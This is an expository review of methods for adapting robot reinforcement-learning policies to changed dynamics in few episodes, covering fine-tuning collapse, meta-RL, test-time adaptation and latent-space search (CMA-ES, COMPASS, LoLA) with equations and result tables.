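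Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that the return can collapse even when the critic is pretrained too. They pretrained policies and critics on recorded data, then discarded the data and continued training by trial and error. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. A third method, CalQL, which was designed for the switch from recorded data to trial and error, also fell and then struggled to get above its starting level. The environment had not changed, so the drop came from the fine-tuning itself.

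The explanation is a "downward spiral" in value estimates. These pretraining methods give low values to actions that are absent from the recorded data, to discourage the policy from choosing them. The first new episodes contain such actions. If the true value of the next state is 10 but the critic estimates 2, the target for the current state is also close to 2, and the error spreads back to earlier states. By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost what it learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues call a temporary drop in performance "unlearning" and a loss that further training can hardly repair "forgetting".

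Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), leaves the policy unchanged for the first 5,000 steps and only collects data. Both networks then train on the new data with SAC, without extra caution about unfamiliar actions. The return still dips, but it recovers quickly. Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. Success rose from 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. A method that started from scratch with the same recorded data in its memory succeeded in none of 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

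Eighteen minutes is fast for reinforcement learning but too long for a budget of five episodes. The warm-up alone would use all five if each episode had 1,000 decisions, as in the walking experiments of Gravina and colleagues.

A later paper, *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026), compared pretrained and randomly initialized critics on six simulated arm tasks, pairing both with the same pretrained policy. Pretraining the critic helped little and sometimes did harm. A pretrained critic estimates the value of actions under the old policy, whereas fine-tuning requires their value under the improved one. A single policy also tends to choose similar actions in a given state, so its data contain few comparisons between good and bad ones. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same data, ran each in the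 environment, and gave the pooled episodes to a new critic. Performance was 26% higher on average than with a pretrained critic. This suggests that episodes from a set of policies could be used twice, first to choose a policy and then to start fine-tuning it, although these policies differed only in their design, random seed or share of the data.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compromises by briefly training a new critic on recorded data before it influences the policy. But two studies from November 2026 found an early advantage for pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pretrained on 64 tasks initially gave a much higher success rate on unseen scenes and objects than a new critic, but the new critic caught up within one iteration and then overtook it. In *Sharing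 Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a robot learning to turn off a stove reached 90.67% success after 1,000 updates from a pretrained start and 64.00% from a new one, and the gap had closed by 5,000 updates. For an agent with very few episodes, the early advantage matters more than the later results.

In the stove experiment, training without replaying data from the 16 earlier tasks reduced average success on those tasks from 89.37% to 20.83%. A robot that fine-tunes itself to a broken motor should keep a copy of its old weights to use after the repair.

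Holding the policy close to recent behaviour also does not always prevent a collapse. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examined methods that keep training the policy to imitate the data in memory. Once the original data are gone, the policy imitates its own poor early attempts, its actions become less varied, and the critic has too few useful examples. Switching off the imitation prevented this.

Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Flow Gradient*, show that the first updates can harm a policy even when the critic is good. They started from a policy that solved a precise insertion task about half the time. Direct updates from a new critic drove success to zero for roughly half of the training budget, even though the critic could also learn from demonstrations. They then froze a well-trained critic and moved the original policy one step along the critic's gradient. A step only 0.01% as long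 as the weight vector halved success. Successful training runs ended hundreds of times further from the original policy, so distance alone doesn't explain the drop.

Tang and colleagues therefore limit how much the actions may change from one episode to the next:

$$d(\theta, \theta') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{(s,\epsilon) \in \mathcal{B}} \left\lVert f_{\theta'}(s,\epsilon) - f_\theta(s,\epsilon) \right\rVert^2}.$$

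The policy $f_\theta$ turns a state $s$ and random noise $\epsilon$ into a short sequence of actions, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a fixed sample of states and noise. If an episode's updates change the actions by more than 0.01, the algorithm scales back the weight change to stay within that limit. Over seven simulated tasks, the final score averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the best of six other methods. Each method had 1.4 million steps. With only five episodes, the limit would let the policy's actions move at most 0.05 from their starting values, which protects the policy but leaves little room to adapt.

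### Training a policy to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning moves most of this work into training. The agent trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution $p$, with the objective of performing well after a little experience of each.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which looks for initial weights from which a single gradient step helps:

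$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[R_M(\pi_{\theta'_M})\right], \qquad \theta'_M = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta R_M(\pi_\theta).$$

The objective measures only the return after the gradient step, so the initial policy may be mediocre. At test time, the robot runs a few episodes and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. It can make more updates if it has more data.

MAML assumes that one set of initial weights is a short gradient step from a good policy for every task, and that the new task resembles the training tasks. Even if both assumptions hold, the gradient for that step is an average over a few noisy episodes. Because the training objective is an average over tasks, the step can make the policy worse on some of them, a problem that *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) examines.

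*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) adapts at test time without gradients, using a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed while its internal memory changes. The network carries this memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the observation, the last action, the reward for that action and a signal that marks the end of an episode. The memory persists when a new episode begins in the same environment, so a failed first attempt can influence the second.

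As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RL² maximises the total reward over a series of episodes in each task. Exploring early raises the reward later, so the agent learns to explore without a programmed rule. The objective differs slightly from few-shot robustness, which ignores the reward collected during the trials, so an agent trained for that measure could explore more. RL² needs training tasks that pose the same kind of uncertainty as the test task, since the network learns how to explore from them.

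PEARL separates working out the task from acting. Its policy is latent-conditioned, with $z$ describing the task, and a second network, the encoder, estimates $z$ from experience. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) and *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describe the test-time procedure:

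1. Draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Run an episode with this $z$ held constant.
3. Pass the recorded states, actions and rewards to the encoder, which gives a narrower distribution over $z$.
4. Draw a new $z$ from it and return to step 2.

Suppose a reward is hidden at one of eight places on a circle. In each episode, PEARL picks a likely place and goes straight there, as if its guess were certain. Finding the reward would take 4.5 episodes on average if each wrong guess ruled out only that place. Passing several places in one episode would be better.

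VariBAD updates its beliefs about the task at every step and gives the policy both its best guess and its uncertainty, so the policy can learn when gathering information is worth a detour. According to *VariBAD* (2019), its agent explored close to the theoretical optimum in a small grid world, and from the third episode it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. The method's only stated assumption is that a distribution of training tasks is available. The beliefs it learns fit that distribution, so they may be misleading for a task outside it.

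Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) infers the dynamics within half a second. In simulation, the designers know the exact conditions, which they describe by 17 numbers, including motor strength, friction and the height of the ground. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) describes how one network compresses these into eight numbers, $z_t$, while a walking policy learns to use them. On a real robot nobody knows the 17 numbers. A further network $\phi$ therefore estimates $z_t$ from the last 50 states $x$ and actions $a$, as *RMA* (2021) sets out:

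$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

If a weak motor and a heavy load call for the same correction, $z_t$ can be the same for both, so the robot does not need to identify the fault. Training $\phi$ is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the correct $z_t$. The robot gathers the training data while walking with $\phi$'s imperfect estimates, so the data also cover the states that wrong estimates lead to. A follow-up for a two-legged robot, *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), adds a third stage in which the policy learns to cope with errors in these estimates.

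RMA uses no trial episodes, rewards or resets at test time. The fault-tolerant policy of Gravina and colleagues works the same way but with a shorter history and a larger summary. Both depend on a simulator that varies the relevant conditions during training.

### Does learned adaptation beat plain fine-tuning?

All these methods take more effort to train than a single policy trained on many tasks at once. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022) tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. They compared ordinary training on many tasks followed by fine-tuning with three meta-reinforcement-learning methods: PEARL, RL² and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML.

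On Coinrun, a platform game, each agent trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps to adapt to each of 20 new ones. Plain fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest scores. Reptile improved less, and RL² didn't improve. On simulated robot-arm tasks, fine-tuning matched Reptile, while PEARL started at the same level as both but didn't improve. On Atari games, with 100,000 steps per new game, PEARL again failed to adapt, and training from scratch did about as well as any form of pretraining.

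Zhao and colleagues suggest that PEARL's encoder never learned to extract useful information because it didn't have to. A single camera image is enough to distinguish lifting a block from pushing a button. An image doesn't reveal changed dynamics such as a weak motor, because the robot looks the same as a healthy one until it moves. In the paper's terms, such a fault is a variation of a known task, and earlier studies had found meta-reinforcement learning effective for those variations. The study is therefore better evidence about new tasks than about damaged robots. At 1,000 decisions per episode, 2 million steps would be 2,000 episodes.

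Park and Lee (2025), in *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network*, come closer to the problem of changed environments because they tested variations outside the training range. A simulated half-cheetah trained to run forwards at speeds from 0 to 3 had to run backwards at 2. An ant trained on directions covering half a circle had to walk in a direction from the other half. The dynamics changed for two other robots, whose body mass was multiplied by at most 2.34 in training and by 2.65 in the test.

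MAML hardly improved on the new tasks. PEARL and VariBAD failed to adapt to the new rewards and improved only slightly under the new dynamics. Park and Lee think that a new reward leads the robot to states absent from the encoder's training data, whereas a modest change in mass keeps it in states similar to those in training. This gives some hope that such methods can adapt to small physical faults.

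Their own method, the Adaptive Policy Backbone, splits the policy into three parts:

$$\pi(s) = h(f(g(s))).$$

All training tasks share the nonlinear network $f$, the backbone, and each has its own linear layers $g$ and $h$ before and after it. At test time the backbone stays frozen while new linear layers learn by trial and error. Park and Lee bound the total error from using an imperfect backbone by

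$$2L\, \lVert h \rVert\, N\, \epsilon_{\max},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the backbone's output can change, $N$ is the number of inputs to the backbone that training did not cover, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest distance from such an input to the nearest covered one. More varied training tasks reduce $N$ and usually $\epsilon_{\max}$. The bound assumes that the backbone is perfect wherever training did cover it.

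Another theorem is meant to show that linear layers are enough to turn one task's best policy into another's when the tasks differ only in how their states are labelled. But the theorem allows the output layer to differ from state to state, which lets a linear map turn any policy into any other. The layer $h$ in the experiments is the same in every state, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

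The Adaptive Policy Backbone improved on all six new tasks. Its advantage over TD3, a standard algorithm that learned each new task from scratch, was small on most tasks, and Park and Lee acknowledge that it does not learn significantly faster. Even a backbone with random weights gave competent policies. The method used exploration noise and initial scale settings specific to individual test tasks, while the meta-learning baselines ran with their default settings. Each round of updates used ten episodes, so a budget of ten episodes would allow only one round.

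### When earlier learning gets in the way

Fine-tuning assumes that a policy for the old conditions is a good starting point. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, using series of progressively harder tasks. They compared PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm behind the Line of Policies, with evolutionary methods.

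In one series of tasks, a network had to report whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd, first for two inputs and eventually for six. CMA-ES, which evolves the weights, and NEAT, which evolves both the weights and the connections, solved every level. PPO got no further than the first level, but it solved the six-input task perfectly when it started there, so what it had learned on the easier version hindered it. NEAT did slightly worse when it started with six inputs than when it worked up to them.

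In a maze where a simple rolling robot had to pass seven points in order, NEAT reached five on average and PPO only one. MAP-Elites explored the whole maze but earned little reward, because it reached the end without passing the points in order. Its behaviour descriptor was the robot's position, which doesn't record the route. When Nisioti and colleagues replaced the rolling robot with a four-legged ant, NEAT lost its advantage and reached only the first point.

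These results show that continuing gradient training from an old solution can do worse than starting again. A variant of PPO that receives the current goal as an extra input, which should help when tasks change, also stopped at the first point in the maze. Nisioti and colleagues did not test other reinforcement learning methods designed for transfer, and acknowledge that some might do well. The results don't support using evolution to adapt a damaged walking robot in a few episodes, because the algorithms had far more trials than that and the benefit disappeared with the harder body.

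### Adapting without a reward

A robot outside the laboratory often cannot measure its own reward. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, use the critic from training as a substitute. The robot stores recent observations, and every 128 steps it adjusts the policy's weights to raise the critic's estimate for those observations, while the critic stays frozen.

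The researchers call this basic version QMAX. Their improved version, TEMPO, minimises

$$-\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left[ Q(o_i, a_i) + \lambda\, H(Z(o_i, a_i)) \right], \qquad a_i = \pi_\theta(o_i).$$

Here $Z$ is the critic's predicted distribution of returns, $Q$ is its mean, and $H$ is its entropy. The entropy term discourages the policy from moving towards actions whose estimates are high but unjustifiably certain. TEMPO also fills its memory with the observations that have the lowest estimates, such as those from a slip, and samples them most often.

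The policies had trained on flat ground with fixed physics. In simulation, a four-legged Unitree Go2 then carried an extra weight on slippery or rocky ground. Averaged over eight combinations of weight and ground, its return was 11.18 without adaptation, 12.48 with QMAX and 14.09 with TEMPO. Most of TEMPO's gain came from the four combinations with the weight on the trunk, where it raised the return from 8.23 to 12.33. With the weight on a lower leg, the return rose only from 14.1 to 15.9. TEMPO also improved a policy that already used RMA, so the two methods can work together.

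On a real Go2 with weights on two legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score over five walking commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and all five scores improved. At 50 decisions a second, four minutes is 12,000 decisions, or twelve 20-second episodes, which is close to a realistic test budget. The policy was updated only about 94 times in those four minutes.

A similar kind of update destroyed a policy in Tang and colleagues' experiments, which used a new critic and an insertion task that needed high precision. Alfarra and colleagues instead froze a critic that had trained with the policy, made small updates, and studied walking, which tolerates small errors. When their simulated robot returned to normal ground, it immediately matched the original policy's performance.

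But TEMPO's loop does not measure whether the robot walks better after adapting. The critic learned its values under the old physics, and if they are wrong for the damaged robot, further updates will not correct them. The critic also learned the old reward, so it can't help when the goal changes. A designer who can measure return even occasionally could run the old and adapted policies once each and keep the one with the higher return.

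### Learning from what an action did

Besides the critic's estimate, the difference between an action's expected and actual results is a signal available without a reward. For example, if a robot lifts an uneven bar and the left end drops, the grip was too far to the right. A score for the failed attempt would not show which way to move. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method built around such differences.

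SCOUT has a latent vector $q$ that stands for hidden properties such as the bar's centre of mass. Two networks take $q$ as an input. One is the policy, and the other is a dynamics model $f$ that predicts the result of an action. After $T$ attempts, the robot measures how badly $q$ explains what happened,

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert f(q, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2,$$

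where $E$ compresses the observed result into a short list of numbers. It then improves $q$ by a few steps of gradient descent,

$$q \leftarrow q - \alpha\, \nabla_q L(q),$$

and the policy uses the new $q$ for the next attempt. All the network weights stay fixed. Training takes place in simulation, on sequences that deliberately include wrong actions. It runs the same updates of $q$ and then adjusts the networks and the initial $q$ until the policy's next action is correct. This is MAML's idea applied to a short vector instead of the whole network.

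Li and colleagues counted the attempts needed for success on five simulated tasks with hidden properties, with 400 runs for each.

| Method | Slide a brick | Push a bar | Pick up a bar | Open a box | Turn a tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.39 | 7.95 | 4.96 | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| PEARL-style encoder | 5.03 | 4.51 | 4.89 | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| Network that reads past attempts | 3.92 | 4.65 | 3.36 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
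| SCOUT | 3.37 | 4.14 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

Most of the benefit came from using past attempts at all. Compared with a network that simply reads them, SCOUT needed about half an attempt fewer on the first three tasks and almost no fewer on the last two, which have only two possible answers. The difference was larger for doors that look alike but open in different directions, where the robot had up to 20 steps. The network that reads past attempts opened 68% of them, while SCOUT opened 83% with one gradient step on $q$ and 97% with five. SCOUT needed 1.8 to 2.7 attempts on average to pick up a real uneven bar, depending on its centre of mass, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 without adaptation.

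To test adaptation to unfamiliar dynamics, Li and colleagues divided the range of each hidden property into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on the other two. The adaptive policy needed 3.36 attempts to slide a brick in the unseen segments, compared with 3.14 in the familiar ones. It needed 4.56 attempts to pick up a bar, compared with 2.25, and 6.34 to push one, compared with 4.48. A policy that never adapts but had trained on the whole range needed 4.96 attempts to pick up a bar and 7.95 to push one. This test is milder than Park and Lee's because the unseen values all lay between familiar ones, but the gain from adapting still shrank on two of the three tasks.

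## What is gained by searching a latent input instead of the weights?

Latent search keeps the weights $\theta$ of a latent-conditioned policy fixed and uses the result of each trial to choose the next value of the input $z$. When $z = 0.4$ gives a faster walk than $z = 0.2$, it makes sense to try 0.6. The agent only has to solve

$$\max_z R_{M'}(\pi_{\theta,z}).$$

The best value of $z$ is at least as good as any handful of values chosen beforehand, but the best policy for the damaged robot may be one that the network can't produce at any $z$. The best policy that latent search can find therefore lies between the best from selection and the best from adapting the weights, but the agent has to search only perhaps ten numbers instead of ten thousand or more.

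### Ten numbers or ten thousand

The noise in a policy gradient from five episodes grows with the number of weights, and the same is true of a search by random changes. Suppose the return is a linear function of $d$ numbers, with gradient $g$. The agent doesn't know $g$, so it makes $n$ random changes $\epsilon_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and measures how much each one changes the return. Its estimate of the gradient is

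$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot \epsilon_i)\, \epsilon_i.$$

Every trial adds something along the true gradient, and a random error in each of the $d - 1$ directions at right angles to it. The squared cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ averages exactly $n/(n+d-1)$, so the typical alignment is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d-1}}.$$

An alignment of 1 means the agent moves in the best direction, and 0 means the step is useless. For a small step of fixed length, the increase in return is proportional to the alignment.

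| Numbers to adjust | Alignment after 20 trials | Trials for an alignment of 0.71 (45 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 9,999 |

Even if an agent solved for the gradient as accurately as the 20 measurements allow, it would get perfect alignment for ten numbers but still only 0.04 for 10,000, because 20 measurements contain too little information about 10,000 unknowns.

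The table makes ordinary policy-gradient training look worse than it is. This kind of training randomises the actions rather than all the weights at once. A robot with twelve motors has only twelve numbers to vary at each step, and backpropagation calculates exactly how every weight affects them. Training also doesn't rely on a single score, because the rewards at individual steps help to show which actions were good. A critic estimates how the return would change with each action, which gives a direction for changing every weight without any random trials. TEMPO used a critic in this way to improve a real robot's walk with about twelve episodes' worth of data. With a critic, the number of weights matters less than whether the critic's estimates are right in the changed environment.

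The table also compares each step only with the best direction inside the space being searched. If no value of $z$ produces a good limp, the search won't find one, even if every step aligns perfectly with that direction.

### How CMA-ES picks the next candidates

Much of the work on latent search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), the algorithm that Nisioti and colleagues used to evolve whole networks. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how it works. The algorithm keeps a cloud of likely values, described by a centre $m$, an overall width $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which sets the cloud's shape. Each round has five steps:

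1. Draw $\lambda$ candidates, $z_k = m + \sigma y_k$, where $y_k$ is normal with covariance $C$.
2. Run the policy with each candidate and rank them by return.
3. Move $m$ to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the cloud along the steps that worked.
5. Widen the cloud if recent moves of $m$ went the same way, and narrow it if they cancelled out.

In its basic form, step 4 is

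$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p\, p^\top + c_\mu \sum_i w_i\, y_i\, y_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the better half, $w_i$ are the weights from step 3, and $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are learning rates. If the best candidates all combined a high first number with a low second one, the cloud grows longer along that diagonal, and later candidates will fall there more often.

The steps $y_i$ run from the old centre to the good candidates. Hansen compares this with the more obvious choice, which is to measure the spread of the good candidates around their own average. That spread is smallest in the direction of progress, so the search distribution would narrow in the direction where it should widen, and the search could stall on a slope. The vector $p$ is a running sum of the centre's recent moves. It adds information that $y y^\top$ lacks, since $y y^\top$ is the same for a step forwards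 and a step back. In $p$, moves in a consistent direction add up, while moves in opposite directions cancel.

The update uses only the candidates' ranking, so a disastrous fall counts as last place however low its return. CMA-ES also needs no gradients and no reward at individual steps. But it learns the shape of the cloud slowly. Hansen recommends a $c_1$ of about $2/d^2$, or 0.02 for ten dimensions, so the matrix averages over roughly 50 rounds. A usual round size is $4 + 3 \ln d$, rounded down, or ten candidates here. In 20 trials, CMA-ES completes only two rounds, so it has barely begun to learn which directions matter.

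### Searching over physical settings

Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, used CMA-ES for robots trained in an inaccurate simulator. In their method, SO-CMA, $z$ is a list of physical settings such as friction, body mass and joint strength. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new settings, applies them to the simulation and passes them to the policy. In 20 million training steps, a single network can learn a cautious walk for slippery floors, a faster one for floors with good grip, and gaits for conditions in between.

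At test time, SO-CMA searches for the $z$ with the highest return, even if that $z$ doesn't match the true physical settings. Suppose the real robot reacts with a delay that the simulator lacks. No list of masses and frictions describes a delay, but a gait learned for heavily damped joints might still work. RMA infers the conditions from sensor readings and doesn't compare the returns of different gaits, so it has no mechanism for favoring that one.

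Yu and colleagues compared SO-CMA with three baselines. The first was a robust policy, trained on the same random settings without receiving them as input. The second took the last ten observations as input. The third, UPOSI, combined a policy like SO-CMA's with a network that estimated the settings from ten observations. All three continued training in the test environment with PPO, for as many steps as SO-CMA's search took. Most tests moved a robot from one physics simulator, DART, to another, MuJoCo, which handles contact with the ground differently.

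| Robot and change | Settings in $z$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, new simulator | 2 | No method succeeded |
| Hopper, new simulator | 5 or 10 | Only SO-CMA did well |
| Walker, new simulator and 8 ms delay | 8 | SO-CMA level with the robust policy, ahead of the others |
| Half-cheetah, new simulator and 50 ms delay | 11 | SO-CMA level with UPOSI, ahead of the others |
| Hopper, soft foot instead of a rigid one | 5 | Only SO-CMA succeeded |
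| Four-legged Minitaur, more realistic motors | 25 | SO-CMA walked; the robust policy sank to the ground |

The advantage of searching $z$ is consistency, since one of the baselines did as well on the walker and the half-cheetah. The hopper results also show that $z$ can have too few dimensions. With only two settings varied in training, the network probably never learned a gait that would work in the new simulator, so the search could not find one.

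The search took 30,000 to 50,000 steps. Yu and colleagues estimate that 50,000 steps of fine-tuning take 100 to 300 episodes, depending on how soon the robot falls. SO-CMA runs each candidate three times and averages the returns, so one round takes 24 episodes with five settings and 30 with ten. A robot limited to 20 episodes couldn't finish a single round. The evidence is also thin, with three training runs per test and no real robot. No baseline used randomly drawn values of $z$, which would have been a useful comparison because random picks did well in Cully and colleagues' archive.

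In a follow-up, *Fast Model-based Policy Search for Universal Policy Networks*, Semage, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) came much closer to a realistic amount of testing, allowing 20 trials of 500 steps each. They chose the trials with a Gaussian process, as Cully and colleagues did for gaits. They also tried giving the process a first guess by running many values of $z$ in many simulated environments before the test and entering each value's average return as a noisy observation. Some values worked fairly well in almost every environment, which makes them good places to start.

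The test environments had unknown physical settings and an extra drag that was absent from training. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes after the search. The policy trained with domain randomisation had the same amount of extra training in the test environment as the search used.

| Robot | Unknown settings | Domain randomisation | Latent search | Latent search with first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
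| Walker | 2 | 1,530 | 1,354 | 1,603 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 4,582 | 3,986 | 4,051 |
| Hopper | 2 | 1,604 | 1,930 | 1,929 |
| Walker | 5 | 942 | 1,147 | 1,187 |
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 1,784 | 2,261 | 2,311 |
| Hopper | 5 | 1,323 | 1,520 | 1,541 |

With five unknown settings, plain latent search beat the randomised policy by 15% to 27% on all three robots. With two, it did so only on the hopper, presumably because one policy can cover a narrow range of conditions fairly well. The first guess added 18% on the walker with two settings and less than 4% elsewhere. MAML, with the same extra interaction, returned between 376 and 658 on every robot. These returns are so far below all the others that we can conclude little from the comparison about meta-learning in general.

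These results support latent search at 20 trials, but each row covers only one changed environment. Semage and colleagues also started every trial from the same state, which removes much of the chance variation that would mislead a search on a real robot.

### Letting regions of the latent space specialise

In SO-CMA, the designer decides what $z$ means. Chalumeau, Bonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search*, let training decide. Their method, COMPASS, solves planning problems such as finding the shortest round trip through 100 cities. The policy builds a route one city at a time, and $z$ is a list of 16 numbers between −1 and 1 with no fixed meaning. Each training step works as follows:

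1. Draw a problem and several random values $z_1, \dots, z_N$.
2. Build a route with each value.
3. Find the best one, $i^* = \arg\max_i R(\tau_i)$, and discard the rest.
4. Update the shared weights along $(R_{i^*} - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_{i^*} \mid z_{i^*})$, where $b$ is a baseline.

If one region of the latent space happens to be slightly better at tightly clustered cities, it gets all the training on those problems, so its lead grows. Other regions come to lead on other problems in the same way. The differences between policies come from this competition, without the discriminator that DIAYN and SMERL need, and each difference exists because it improved the result on some problem. However, training needs varied problems. With a single environment, the best $z$ would often just be the luckiest, and nothing would make the regions differ. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge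 that the training problems limit the variety of policies, and suggest adding a separate diversity reward.

For a new problem, COMPASS runs several CMA-ES searches in parallel, starting from points spread across the latent space, because several distant regions may contain good policies. Chalumeau and colleagues compared it with three other methods: sampling repeatedly from one policy, choosing from a fixed set of 16 or 32 specialised policies (Poppy), and fine-tuning more than 10,000 numbers inside the network by gradient (EAS). All the methods trained on problems with 100 stops. In the tests, each method had 1,600 attempts per problem, and each attempt consisted of one route from every possible starting city. The table shows how much longer each method's best solution was than a conventional solver's.

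| Method | Round trip, 100 cities | Round trip, 200 cities | Delivery routes, 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, repeated sampling | 0.185% | 2.513% | 6.264% |
| Fixed set (Poppy) | 0.013% | 1.007% | 6.144% |
| Fine-tuning (EAS) | 0.161% | 0.672% | 2.460% |
| Latent search (COMPASS) | 0.002% | 0.348% | 2.098% |

On familiar problems, the fixed set did far better than fine-tuning. On problems twice the size of those in training, fine-tuning did better, and for delivery routes the fixed set was hardly better than a single policy. This would be expected if the stored policies become less suitable as the problems change. Latent search did best in every comparison. It also beat the other three methods on 18 sets of problems that Chalumeau and colleagues had distorted, for instance by pulling the cities into clusters.

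Fine-tuning did better than COMPASS when each method could also solve rotated copies of the same problem. On the largest delivery problems, fine-tuning combined with a guided search was 0.05% better than the conventional solver, while COMPASS was 2.49% worse with the copies and 2.10% worse without them. The latent input's sixteen numbers may be too few for a problem that has changed a lot, and Chalumeau and colleagues suggest trying more.

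Route planning is easier than controlling a robot because a bad attempt wastes only computing time and the score is based on the best route found in 1,600 attempts. A route found by luck is as good as any other, since the driver can follow it, but one lucky episode is not enough for a damaged robot, which has to walk again afterwards.

### Working out z from a reward

Adaptation can also start from a behavioural foundation model, a network that has learned thousands of ways of moving without being given a task. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) studies how to adapt four such models.

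Such a model has features $\varphi(s)$, a list of numbers that describe a state, and a policy $\pi_z$ for every vector $z$ of the same length. Each $\pi_z$ is trained to maximize the reward $\varphi(s) \cdot z$. If the features were only height and forward speed, $z = (1, 0)$ would produce a policy that stands tall, and $z = (0, 1)$ one that runs.

Once somebody specifies a real reward $r$, linear regression finds the made-up reward closest to it on recorded states:

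$$z_r = \arg\min_z\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[(r(s) - \varphi(s) \cdot z)^2\right].$$

The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ can be used without any trial episodes, but it may be a poor choice. A reward for moving at exactly 2 metres per second is not a linear function of speed, so with the two features above, the regression could express only "faster is better" or "slower is better". Learned features are richer but can still miss part of the reward, and few of the recorded states may earn any reward. Sikchi and colleagues therefore asked whether the model already contains better policies than the one it returns, and whether a few episodes are enough to find them.

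### ReLA and LoLA

Both methods start at $z_r$ and keep the policy's weights fixed. They also reuse a pretrained network $\psi(s,a,z)$, which predicts the discounted sum of the features that $\pi_z$ will encounter after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying this sum by $z_r$ gives the expected return for the part of the reward that the features capture.

ReLA (residual latent adaptation) learns the part that is missing. It splits the critic in two,

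$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r + Q_{\text{res}}(s,a),$$

freezes the first term and trains a small network for the second on the new episodes. It then moves $z$ uphill,

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, \nabla_z\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[Q(s, \pi_z(s))\right],$$

by differentiating through the critic and the fixed policy. The vector $z$ has up to a few hundred components, while the policy network has millions of weights.

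LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation) trains no critic. It keeps a normal distribution over $z$ with mean $\mu$, which starts at $z_r$, and repeats these steps:

1. Put the robot in some state, either a normal starting state or one from an earlier run.
2. Draw five values of $z$ and run each for 50 to 250 steps from that same state.
3. Score each run by its discounted rewards plus the frozen critic's estimate of what would follow.
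4. Move $\mu$ towards the values that scored above the average of the other runs, and away from those that scored below.

For $k$ runs from one state, with $\bar R_{-i}$ as the average score of the runs other than $i$, step 4 is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\alpha}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\right) \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is essentially the random-perturbation estimate from the earlier calculation. An update uses ten runs in total, and $z$ had 50 or 100 components in most of the simpler tasks, so the formula gives a mediocre but usable alignment of about 0.41 or 0.30. Ten runs of 100 steps use no more steps than one full episode of those tasks, so the robot can make many updates. Starting all five runs from the same state also helps, because differences in score then come mainly from $z$.

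The experiments covered 19 tasks with four simple simulated bodies and 45 with a simulated humanoid that has 69 action dimensions. In 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the policy from the regression by about 10% on the simple bodies and 40% on the humanoid. Sikchi and colleagues show that the return on one of the humanoid's movement tasks rose from 48.1 to 247.4 after ten episodes. After 300 episodes, the gains from both methods were roughly 10% to 30% on the simple bodies and 40% to 50% on the humanoid.

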